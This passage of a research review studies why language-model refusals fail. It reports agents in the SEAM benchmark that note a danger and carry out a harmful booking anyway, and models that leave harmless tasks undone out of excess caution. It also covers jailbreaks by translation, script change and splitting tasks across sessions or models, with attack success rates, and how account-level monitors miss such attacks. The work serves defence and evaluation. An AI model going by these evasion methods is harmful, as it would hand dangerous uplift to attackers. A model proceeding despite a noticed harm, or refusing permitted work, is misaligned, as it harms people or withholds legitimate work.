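But they also found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on this direction. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can miss this drop. Suppose translation shrinks every reading in the toy model to 0.6 of its English value. Under rule B, "make a bomb" falls from 2 to 1.2, while "make bread" and "history of bombs" fall from 1 to 0.6. The harmful request still ranks first, so the AUROC is perfect, but the request's score is now below the threshold of 1.5 and the model answers. The composition view predicts this pattern for translation, and it's hard to say whether it is a failure to read or a failure to act.

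*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found shrinkage of about that size when comparing English with several Indian languages in one multilingual model. The harm directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.90, but the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in the Indian languages was only about 60 to 67 per cent as large as in English. These directions appeared in middle layers where a probe could barely tell which language the prompt was in, which is consistent with the language-independent features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The change in activations that accompanied refusal came later and was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction.

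To try to repair the failures, Aziz and colleagues then trained a small classifier on activations, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and added the harm direction whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. Refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 44 to 67 per cent, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 10 to 13 per cent.

The failures that remained differed by model. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier had missed the harm in 94 per cent of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, it had caught the harm in 68 per cent, but the model still didn't refuse after the researchers strengthened the signal. Llama-3.1-8B's failures were evenly split between missed and detected harm. Gemma's remaining failures therefore seem to come from harm going undetected, while Qwen's seem to come more often from detected harm not leading to refusal.

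In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about whether harm is represented at all. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English difference it contained. The figure was under 10 per cent in nearly every case and sometimes negative, though it reached 27 per cent for Swahili in Llama. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local culture gave almost the same result as literal translations, so unfamiliar cultural references weren't the main obstacle.

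Aziz and colleagues also tested Amharic and Swahili, on similar models, and could detect harm in both languages. The results may disagree because Oppong and colleagues took their direction from English alone, so it may include features of English wording. Averaging over ten languages would cancel most of those features. The two groups also used different prompts.

### Requests in another script

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, November 2026) altered only how 200 harmful AdvBench requests were written, a smaller change than translating them. The three altered forms were Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits, as many people write it online; ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in Latin characters; and leetspeak, which is English with digits in place of some letters.

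Arabizi, ITRANS and Leetspeak each rule out a different explanation for the failures. Arabizi has no standard spelling, so a model can learn it only from examples. A model could in principle work out ITRANS from the rules of the Hindi script, and Leetspeak involves no foreign language. The table shows how ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, responded to the requests.

| Change of script | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) | Off-topic reply before (%) | Off-topic reply after (%) | On-topic reply after (%) |
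|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to Arabizi | 93.2 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 64.2 | 5.0 |
| Hindi script to ITRANS | 92.5 | 31.8 | 1.4 | 57.5 | 8.7 |
| English to Leetspeak | 98.0 | 47.8 | 0.1 | 51.8 | 0.4 |

Refusals fell sharply, but the models mostly wrote about something other than what was requested. Specific, usable harmful content appeared in 1 per cent of the 12,000 responses, and no model produced it for more than 4.5 per cent of the requests in any altered script.

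This affects how to interpret studies that count every non-refusal as a successful attack. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, reported success rates of 97 to 99 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B for Chinese, Korean and Hindi requests written in Latin letters. They discarded replies that were too short or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply about the wrong subject would still have counted as a success.

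### Could the models read the altered text?

A model that refuses a request has probably read it, but it may also have read requests it didn't refuse. Bin Safi therefore built two tests of reading in which refusal couldn't affect the result.

In one test, the model converted the altered text back to its usual script, and Bin Safi compared the output with the correct version. Five of six models got at least half the characters right on more than 97 per cent of the ITRANS requests. A model might do this letter by letter without understanding the text, so the other test measured comprehension. She gave the model the altered request with four similar requests in the usual script and asked which one matched. She read the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D rather than having it write a reply, and repeated each question with the right answer in every position, because small models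 often favour one letter. She also dropped any combination of model and script in which the model couldn't reliably pick out an exact copy of the text.

In ten of the twelve remaining combinations, the models chose correctly more than 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Accuracy was lower, at 47 to 76 per cent, when the options were in English and the models couldn't match sounds or spellings. In the starkest case, Qwen3-4B matched 78.5 per cent of Arabizi requests to their Arabic versions but refused only 5 per cent of them, compared with 94 per cent in Arabic.

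Models refused 18 per cent of the individual requests whose meaning they could identify, and 8 per cent of the others. They didn't refuse the other 82 per cent of the requests they could identify, but this is not a compliance rate, because their replies were rarely on topic.

Picking the right meaning from four options is also easier than working it out unprompted. Bin Safi's next experiment suggests that the models don't work out the meaning when they reply directly. She asked five models to convert each request to its usual script, then sent them their own conversion. Refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate for ITRANS requests rose from 34 to 86 per cent. The increases were generally larger where the conversion was more accurate, and Llama-3.2-3B, which converted Leetspeak badly, refused less often than before.

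### Removing the refusal direction

The models still refused some requests in altered scripts. To test whether these refusals came from the usual mechanism, Bin Safi removed the refusal direction found in the ordinary script while the models responded to the altered one.

| Model | Altered script | Direction removed | Refusals tested | Became compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Arabizi | Arabic | 17 | 100 |
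| Gemma-3-1B | Arabizi | Arabic | 29 | 72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Arabizi | Arabic | 38 | 45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Leetspeak | English | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Leetspeak | English | 46 | 0 |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect in any row. Arabizi refusals therefore depend on the same direction as Arabic refusals, at least in Gemma models. The other models refused too few Arabizi requests to test this.

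Bin Safi concludes that Leetspeak refusals rely on something the English direction doesn't capture. The evidence for Llama is reasonable, since removing the direction undid 22 to 30 per cent of its refusals in plain English and at most 2 per cent in Leetspeak. For Gemma, the evidence depends on how refusals are counted. When she counted them by matching words, removal undid 94 per cent in plain English and 26 per cent in Leetspeak. But when a judge model scored the replies, removal at a neighbouring layer undid 26 per cent of the plain English refusals, no more than in Leetspeak.

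If Leetspeak has its own route to refusal, it may resemble the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that did not depend on the requested action when a prompt spelled out "bomb" in letters. Comparing refusals of harmless and harmful Leetspeak requests on the same topics would test this.

### Misread, or recognised and ignored?

The off-topic replies in Bin Safi's study suggest that the models hadn't worked out what the request was, although they could have. A model that had recognised a request and merely failed to refuse should have answered it. The replies are therefore evidence against the rival view that models recognise harm and don't refuse, even though Bin Safi's description of her result as a failure to act on meaning sounds like that view. When the models did work out the request, they refused. Across the ten models, those that engaged more with harmless Arabizi also refused more harmful Arabizi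 (r = 0.96), as expected if refusal depends on reading.

Translation into a natural language gives the rival view more support, because models often do answer translated requests and the harm is often readable. But lower harm scores in low-resource languages suggest that the models' reading of harm is weakened in most cases. The clearest exceptions are the Qwen2.5 failures that persisted after Aziz and colleagues strengthened the harm signal.

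None of this shows that topic and intent weaken separately, but results from Yoruba hint that they might. Aziz and colleagues could detect harm in Yoruba prompts when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which mostly differ from the harmful ones in topic. Ifebi and colleagues used closer pairs, such as a letter inciting violence against a group and a letter encouraging peace towards it, and their probes' accuracy for Yoruba fell almost to chance in the later layers. Models may therefore still represent a dangerous topic in Yoruba while representing the user's intent less clearly. But Aziz and colleagues measured earlier layers, which could also explain the difference. Translating Schwarz's matched pairs and measuring both sets of prompts at the same layer would settle which explanation is right.

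## Decomposition: when no single request contains the harmful intent

Unlike translation, decomposition splits a task across several requests, so none of them contains the whole task. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone building a robot who asks about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. A model could correctly identify the topic and intent of each question without knowing that the person is building a robot. If the project were a weapon, the harm would come from the purpose that connects the questions, which doesn't appear in any of them.

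Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition. A user divides a harmful aim h into requests q₁ to qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

Here ⊨ means "is enough to achieve", so the requests achieve the aim together but not individually. The definition allows some of the requests to look harmful. For example, writing a phishing email isn't enough to steal a password, because someone has to send it, but a model should still refuse to write one.

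Whether decomposition is a failure of refusal training depends on the individual questions. If a model should answer each one for anyone else who asked, answering is correct, and judging topic and intent better wouldn't help. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that permitted answers can combine into a forbidden one under almost any rule for what to permit. They proposed treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

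In practice, refusal training stops some decomposed tasks, or at least parts of them, because models don't treat every part as harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48 per cent of the partial questions from *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025).

### A safe model combined with an unsafe one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes early experiments that paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that is more willing to comply but less capable. The strong model received only harmless work. One experiment had 300 tasks, each asking for working code with a deliberate security flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results.

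Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded in about 3 per cent of tasks at most. Together they succeeded in 43 per cent. Dividing the task but giving every part to the same model hardly helped either of them, so the gain came from combining a capable model with a compliant one. The gain was smaller when the weak model could already do much of the work. Mixtral 8x7B, for instance, succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks alone and 31 per cent with Opus.

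In this experiment, one request did contain the harmful intent, but it went to the weak model. Better refusal training for Opus wouldn't have helped unless it had made Opus refuse ordinary programming requests. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a harmful output.

### How much does the strong model add?

Measuring the strong model's contribution requires tasks that the weak model can't do and the strong model won't do when asked directly. Existing tests were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, refused fewer than 0.1 per cent of the questions in a leading test of hazardous knowledge. Brown and colleagues generated thousands of multiple-choice questions and kept about 1 per cent. The main set had 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong, but several strong, less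 restricted models agreed on the answers.

They define uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the success rate with the strong model's help and r_weak is the weak model's success rate alone. The table gives success rates for several strong models, with Qwen2.5-7B as the weak model.

| Strong model | Asked directly (%) | Best jailbreak (%) | Best decomposition (%) |
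|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Decomposition had the biggest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. But the jump in score from 1 to 51 per cent overstates the uplift, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Qwen scored 28 to 33 per cent when it answered the partial questions itself, so GPT-5 probably added about 20 percentage points.

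Uplift also depends on which other models the attacker can use. Help from GPT-5 added 37 points to the score of Llama 3.1 405B, which refused many of the direct questions. Qwen3-235B, an open model, scored 73 per cent with or without GPT-5's help.

Decomposition helped by avoiding refusals. Dividing a question doesn't generally make it easier, and when GPT-4.1 would answer a question directly, decomposition lowered accuracy.

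The composition view predicts that each part's harm score will fall below the level at which a model refuses other requests. A plot of Llama-3-8B's activations by Brown and colleagues gives some indirect support. Jailbreak prompts lay near questions that models refuse, while partial questions mostly lay near hazardous-knowledge questions that models answer. Dividing a task into more parts made the parts look more harmless. However, the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so its distances can mislead. A better test would compare the harm scores of the parts a model answered with those of the parts it refused.

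### The same task with less context

If models fail to refuse because they can't see the other parts of a harmful task, hiding those parts should make misuse easier. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested this with nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on one phishing task and one task involving an incendiary weapon. They sent the parts in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. A run succeeded if it produced at least half the items on a checklist.

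Average success rose from 18.7 per cent with a single prompt to 26 per cent over several turns and 37.4 per cent across separate sessions. Refusals accounted for a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions, so the increase was at least partly due to weaker safeguards. Models can evidently use the connection between the parts when it is in their context. But two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no meaningful increase. Two tasks aren't enough to rank the models.

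Liao and colleagues used many more tasks, with 600 harmful aims drawn equally from 12 fields. A model without refusal training turned each aim into five neutral questions. The model under test answered each question in a separate session, and the first model then combined the answers. Only the answering model varied. Four language models compared the final texts in pairs and voted for the one that would help more with the harmful aim. A text needed at least three votes to win.

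Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families tended to beat smaller ones. Averaged over all the models, 90 per cent of answers contained no refusal. GPT-5.2 fully refused less than 2 per cent of questions and partly refused another 19 per cent, yet its answers remained competitive; a partial refusal can still contain useful information. DeepSeek-Chat, which fully refused 11 per cent of questions, was less useful to the attacker.

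The comparisons rank the answering models, but they don't measure how much those models added to what the unrestricted model could have written alone. Some judges also agreed poorly with each other.

A theorem in the same paper links this risk to scale:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

R is the chance that a model's answers to k questions combine into something forbidden. R* is the same chance for ideal answers, drawn from the distribution the model is trained to imitate. Here Δ is the average gap between the two distributions of answers, not uplift. As larger models close that gap, R must approach R*.

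The theorem doesn't show that R* is high, and the limit is very loose. The gap accumulates over an answer, so a difference of 0.01 per token gives Δ = 1 for an answer of 100 tokens. With five questions, the limit is then about 1.6, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

### Defences that remember earlier requests

A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier requests and judges new ones in that context. Brown and colleagues first tested a detector without memory, Llama Guard 3. It distinguished parts of refused questions from parts of answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Fine-tuning it on examples of each attack raised the AUROC to 0.76 for question parts and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

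They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model read them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the fine-tuned Llama Guard. Keeping the most suspicious requests also works better than keeping the most recent ones, since an attacker can fill a record of recent requests with harmless questions. But when they set the system to catch 90 per cent of misuse, between 81 and 87 per cent of its flags were wrong.

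Liao and colleagues propose a defence that searches past requests for ones that serve the same aim as a new request. They call this aim an intent, but it is a purpose, since the text of the questions doesn't express it. Ordinary search tools look for similar meaning and might not connect questions about battery chemistry with ones about motor torque, so the researchers trained a small model on groups of questions that came from the same task. A second model reads the new request with the retrieved ones and decides whether the underlying task is harmful.

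With Llama 3.1 8B as the second model, retrieving one earlier question caught 50 per cent of harmful cases and retrieving five caught 77 per cent. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, stayed above 90 per cent. Using five randomly chosen questions known to come from the same task caught 78 per cent, so better retrieval might not catch many more cases.

Questions from the same task are harder to find when the bank also contains similar questions from other tasks. In a bank of 50,000 real user requests, the top result came from the same task 96 per cent of the time. This fell to 77 per cent when the researchers added such similar questions. In the hardest version of the test, retrieval was much less accurate for harmful tasks (51 to 62 per cent, depending on the search model) than for harmless ones (88 to 96 per cent).

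Isak and Dressman track what a user has obtained instead of inferring what the user wants. Their system, Magnet, checks the model's answers in each session against a list of capabilities that experts consider necessary for an attack. If v₁ to vₙ record which capabilities appeared in each session, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the user's total is

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a capability counts once it has appeared in any session. Magnet flags the user when V includes enough of the capabilities listed for some attack. It caught 75.0 per cent of attacks, compared with 44.6 per cent for a detector that judged each session separately. Adding harmless conversations to the record can't remove anything from V. But Magnet can only detect attacks that experts have already broken down into capabilities.

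Even with a full record, it is hard to tell when a series of requests becomes harmful. Pramod and colleagues built 582 harmful decomposed tasks and 583 harmless counterparts, and used one model to simulate both the agent carrying out the tasks and its tools. Their monitors distinguished harmful tasks from harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.95, but did poorly when they had to raise the alarm after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the harm was complete. This timing matters because an alarm raised too early interrupts work that may be legitimate, and one raised after data has been stolen can't recover it.

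### When one agent has all the facts

Stateful defences rely on the assumption that a model will recognise the harm once it has all the pieces. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *SEAM*, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One screen shows that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another shows that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Nobody intends harm, and neither screen is alarming by itself.

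Each of the 600 scenarios has a harmless twin that changes one fact, such as lowering the temperature to 32 °C. In another version, the user states the danger in one sentence but the screens stay the same. The table gives results for some of the models, and "thinking" means that the model reasons at length before acting.

| Model | Harm carried out, facts only on screens (%) | Harm carried out, danger stated by user (%) | Harmless twin completed (%) |
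|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6 | 10.9 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, thinking | 47.3 | 1.6 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no thinking | 78.0 | 7.4 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking | 51.9 | 2.1 | 98.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2 | 0.0 | 41.8 |

The Qwen and DeepSeek models usually acted safely when the user told them about the danger, but often failed to act on the same facts when those facts were spread across screens. The GPT and Claude models almost never caused harm, but they left more of the harmless work undone, partly out of caution and partly because they failed to finish. Claude Opus 5 at high effort stopped on 24 per cent of the harmless tasks and never completed another 34 per cent.

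With thinking turned off, the DeepSeek model almost never mentioned the fact about the person before causing harm, so it apparently hadn't combined the facts. With thinking on, the failure usually came later, and in at least 63 per cent of its harmful runs the model wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. When Zhou and colleagues showed thinking models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models' answer was to stop in 90 to 97 per cent of harmful tasks. This resembles the failure described by the rival view of jailbreaks, in which a model detects harm but doesn't refuse.

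The problem also occurs outside safety. A control experiment replaced the safety limits with limits on spending or entitlement, and DeepSeek broke them in 93 to 100 per cent of runs when they appeared only on screen. The model seems to have general difficulty acting on information it read several screens earlier.

Tasks like these can also follow the poison-and-antidote pattern, which no additive score can handle. For example, if one guest is allergic to peanuts and another to shellfish, a dish containing just one of these foods is dangerous for one guest and safe for the other.

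The failure in *SEAM* differs from decomposition across sessions because the agent has all the facts it needs. Better training could therefore fix it without any record of the user's past sessions. *SEAM* also suggests that giving a monitor the full history may not be enough, although a monitor that only looks for harm may do better than an agent trying to finish a booking.

### Purpose or information?

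One response to decomposition is to track purpose across requests. Before the explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the attacker asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A system that analyzed these questions together might have detected the danger. A spying campaign cited by Brown and colleagues supports monitoring whole accounts. The attackers divided computer intrusions into plausible requests, and Anthropic responded partly by banning their accounts.

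This monitoring would reduce legitimate users' privacy, because the provider has to keep and search their conversations. They would also face false accusations. If one user in 1,000 is planning harm, and a monitor catches every such user but also flags 10 per cent of the others, about 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong. If the system searches requests from many people, it could flag someone's question because of what a stranger asked. Attackers can spread their requests over several accounts, and stopping them may require identity or payment checks that burden everyone.

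The opposing position is that the harm lies in the information, whatever the asker's purpose. On this view, the Las Vegas questions matter only if the answers helped the attacker do something he couldn't otherwise have done. A web search would presumably have told him whether fireworks were legal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how much the answers change an attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

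leakage = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀)

The attacker gives the correct answer a probability of p₀ before the exchange and p₁ after it. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer. An attacker who already knew the answer learns nothing, so the leakage is zero.

This measure works for a series of answers and doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. But a provider would need to know which conclusions are dangerous and what each user already knows. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage must make the model less useful. A student and an attacker who ask the same question get the same restricted answer, so restrictions based on information affect everyone in fields such as biology and computer security. Tracking purpose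 mainly harms people whose histories happen to look suspicious. Judging each answer separately, as safe-completion training does, isn't enough.

Magnet is a compromise, since it measures the information given but adds it up for each user. It raised few false alarms in testing, with a precision of about 95 per cent. However, the harmless test cases came from ordinary chats and failed attacks, which were not chosen to include professionals who need every item on the list. Someone who teaches staff to recognise phishing might legitimately ask for a fake login page, a convincing email and a way to send it. Because Magnet's record only grows, a teacher who did this work long enough would eventually look like an attacker.

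## Training experiments: does teaching models about intent improve generalisation?

Training experiments are the strongest test of the composition view. If models stop refusing because they combine topic and intent badly, then teaching them to work out what a request asks for should help with kinds of attack that the training didn't include. It also shouldn't make them refuse more harmless requests, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix for past-tense attacks increased over-refusal.

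Any extra safety training may make a model more cautious, and training on disguised requests may only teach it to recognise disguises. To show that teaching a model about intent caused an improvement, experimenters need to compare it with a second model that was trained on the same requests but taught only to refuse them.

### Stating the goal before judging harm

Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers, which label prompts as safe or harmful but don't answer them. The training data was 1,275 prompts with annotators' labels and descriptions of the users' goals. In the simplest version, the classifier writes the user's goal and then the label.

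The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B scored (F1) on two collections of prompts from outside the training data.

| | Label only | Goal, then label |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.631 | 0.670 |
| Trained on the annotated prompts | 0.668 | 0.750 |

Training on labels alone added about 0.04, and so did asking an untrained model to state the goal. Doing both added 0.12, so the model apparently learned something from the descriptions that it didn't learn from the labels. The trained scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same two collections to choose the learning rates.

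Their best classifier came from reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_format × R_label × R_length × R_goal

The whole reward is zero if the label is wrong. R_goal is based on another model's judgement of whether the classifier's description of the goal agrees with the human one. The comparison classifier also had to state a goal, but its reward depended only on the format and the label. Rewarding accurate descriptions of the goal raised the average F1 on five further benchmarks from 0.818 to 0.836. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training.

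The improvement was largest on XSTest (0.904 to 0.958) and on a collection of real conversations (0.685 to 0.743). On WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreaks, the score fell slightly, from 0.871 to 0.863. Accurate goals therefore seem to have helped more with prompts that merely look alarming than with disguised attacks.

Some of the other gains are doubtful. A method that trained the classifier to prefer correct goals over incorrect ones reached 0.812, compared with 0.792 for the simplest version, but its average over ten runs was only 0.795. In a separate experiment, replacing the original dataset's labels with the annotators' own raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding their descriptions raised it to 0.822, so half of the improvement came from better labels.

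These descriptions are also broader than "intent" in the composition view. Annotators wrote what the user was trying to obtain and left out any jailbreak framing. A description such as "Get ways to insult someone" contains both an action and a topic. The classifier learns to restate a request without that framing, which doesn't require it to represent the action and the topic separately.

On WildGuardTest, 69 per cent of the simplest classifier's mistakes were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, often after it had written a goal that repeated the cover story. This supports the composition view, or at least the idea that disguises cause misreading. In a few harmless conversations, though, the classifier read the request correctly and described the goal almost exactly as the best classifier did, but still labelled the prompt harmful.

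### Teaching the answering model

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained the answering models themselves rather than a separate classifier. For the training data, they gave DeepSeek-V3 100 disguised harmful requests along with the undisguised versions. DeepSeek-V3 explained what each request was really asking for and then refused it. They added at least 500 harmless prompts with similar explanations so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse whenever they stated an intent.

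The table shows how often two unfamiliar attacks succeeded. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers. The "adaptive" attack searches for text to put around the request.

| Attack and model | No defence (%) | Extra refusal training (%) | Prompted to state intent (%) | Trained to state intent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 98 | 32 | 19 |
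| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 100 | 89 | 22 |
| PAIR, GPT-4.1 mini | 98 | 96 | 60 | 40 |
| Adaptive, Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 92 | 17 | 7 |
| Adaptive, Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 94 | 92 | 49 |
| Adaptive, GPT-4.1 mini | 63 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

These figures count an attack as successful only if a judge gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score of 10. GPT-4.1 mini's answers to PAIR attacks still averaged 6.5 after the training, so many of the "failed" attacks probably elicited some harmful content.

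Training Llama and GPT-4.1 mini to state the intent of a request made them refuse fewer of XSTest's safe prompts, while extra refusal training made them refuse more. The composition view predicts the drop in both successful attacks and needless refusals, but general caution can't easily explain both.

The extra refusal training used only undisguised harmful requests, so the other models might have done better because they were trained on disguised ones, not because they had learned to state intents. Training a model to refuse the same 100 disguised requests without explaining them would have shown which was the reason.

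Another experiment avoids part of the problem. Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had already succeeded and gave them to the original models again, adding the trained models' descriptions of the intent. GPT-4.1 mini then refused almost every time, and Llama refused much more often than before, so both could evidently refuse these requests when given the intent. Qwen improved much less, which fits the rival view that a model can have the necessary information and still not refuse. The descriptions might also trigger refusal just because their wording sounds harmful.

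### Why plain refusal training generalises badly

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained base models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones with a short apology. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 3.5 per cent of plain harmful requests, but to 50 per cent of those phrased in the past tense and 92 per cent of those phrased persuasively.

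They then sampled many answers to each prompt and scored only the safest one. With 64 samples, the attacks' success rate fell to 20 per cent for the past tense and 32 per cent for persuasion. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge to handle these attacks and that refusal training had failed to bring it out. The test is generous, because a model that answers safely only 5 per cent of the time still produces at least one safe answer in 64 attempts about 96 per cent of the time.

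Their explanation is that a short apology is too easy to learn, so the model gets by on superficial cues. They express this with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how models trained on one kind of data perform on another:

error on new attacks ≤ error on training requests + d + λ

Here d is the distance between the training requests and the new attacks in the model's representations, and λ is the error that training can't remove. Refusal training reduces the error on training requests but may leave d large. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's activations, plain harmful requests were well separated from helpful ones, while the jailbreaks were mixed in with the helpful ones.

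This is close to the toy example in which rules A and B both fit the training data. It also suggests that the model failed to recognise the attacks, although a two-dimensional plot could easily miss a harm signal that a probe would find. It is unclear from the account which superficial cues the model used, and topic is only one candidate.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step under written guidelines, score the safety of its own reasoning, and then refuse. They trained the Llama models to reproduce the reasoning and the refusals without seeing the guidelines.

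| Attack | 8B, refusal training (%) | 8B, reasoning (%) | 70B, refusal training (%) | 70B, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Pretended cipher | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |
| PAIR | 96 | 68 | 94 | 58 |

Reasoning nearly stopped the attacks that put a request inside a persona or pretended code, but it worked less well on attacks that reword the request itself. The composition view can explain the difference, since extra reasoning should help a model more when the original request is still in the prompt than when the requested action has been disguised. The guidelines contained no advice on recognising intent or on historical questions, and Wang and colleagues expect adding some to help.

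They tried something similar against PAIR by adding a reminder at test time to stay careful in virtual situations. PAIR's success rate fell from 58 to 4 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, but only from 94 to 84 per cent in the refusal-trained one. They wrote the reminder after seeing which PAIR attacks had worked, so these results don't test the reminder on an unseen attack.

Part of the improvement came instead from training the model to act on its own safety score. An earlier version of the method taught the model to score its own reasoning, but it could give itself a safety score of 0 and still write a harmful answer. Persona prompts succeeded 30 per cent of the time with reasoning alone, 11 per cent with self-scoring, and 4.5 per cent once the training examples also tied the final answer to the score. That last step repaired the link between judging harm and refusing,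 as the rival view would recommend.

Wang and colleagues tested the models' coding, mathematics and use of tools, but not their responses to harmless requests that look harmful. The results therefore don't rule out that the reasoning models became more suspicious of everything unusual. Reasoning also wasn't necessary for good results. In a comparison based on Llama-3-8B, persuasion succeeded 26 per cent of the time against the reasoning model, but 2 and 4 per cent of the time against models produced by two existing methods that alter internal representations.

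### Connecting harm to refusal

*HARC* works directly on the harm and refusal directions. Before training, the researchers measured how strongly successful jailbreaks activated each direction in Llama-3.1-8B as the model read the prompt.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (gives the model a persona) | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR (rewrites the request) | Suppressed | Present |
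| CodeAttack (hides the request in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN shows the pattern Zhao and colleagues described, in which the model detects harm but doesn't refuse. PAIR fits the composition view better, because rewriting seems to hide the request's purpose. But PAIR's refusal signal is odd, because these prompts got harmful answers and activating the refusal direction normally causes refusal. The researchers took the measurements in a late layer, where the direction may no longer control the decision. They also found the harm direction by comparing AdvBench with ordinary chats at the last token of the instruction, so both topic and punctuation could affect it.

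Once the model began to answer, the harm signal returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and weakly for CodeAttack. Similarly, when given the word puzzle, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only after writing about making a bomb.

The training method tries to make both signals appear together. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

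L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target strength. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises either cosine for being positive. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms teach the model to refuse harmful prompts in words and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The researchers compared the resulting models with six baselines, including the original models. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks, the success rate of CodeAttack alone, and how often the models refused safe XSTest prompts. RepBend is another method that reshapes representations.

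| Model and training | Average attack success (%) | CodeAttack success (%) | XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama, refusal examples only | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama, RepBend | 7.8 | 29.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama, coupled directions | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, refusal examples only | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
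| Qwen, RepBend | 1.9 | 2.5 | 100.0 |
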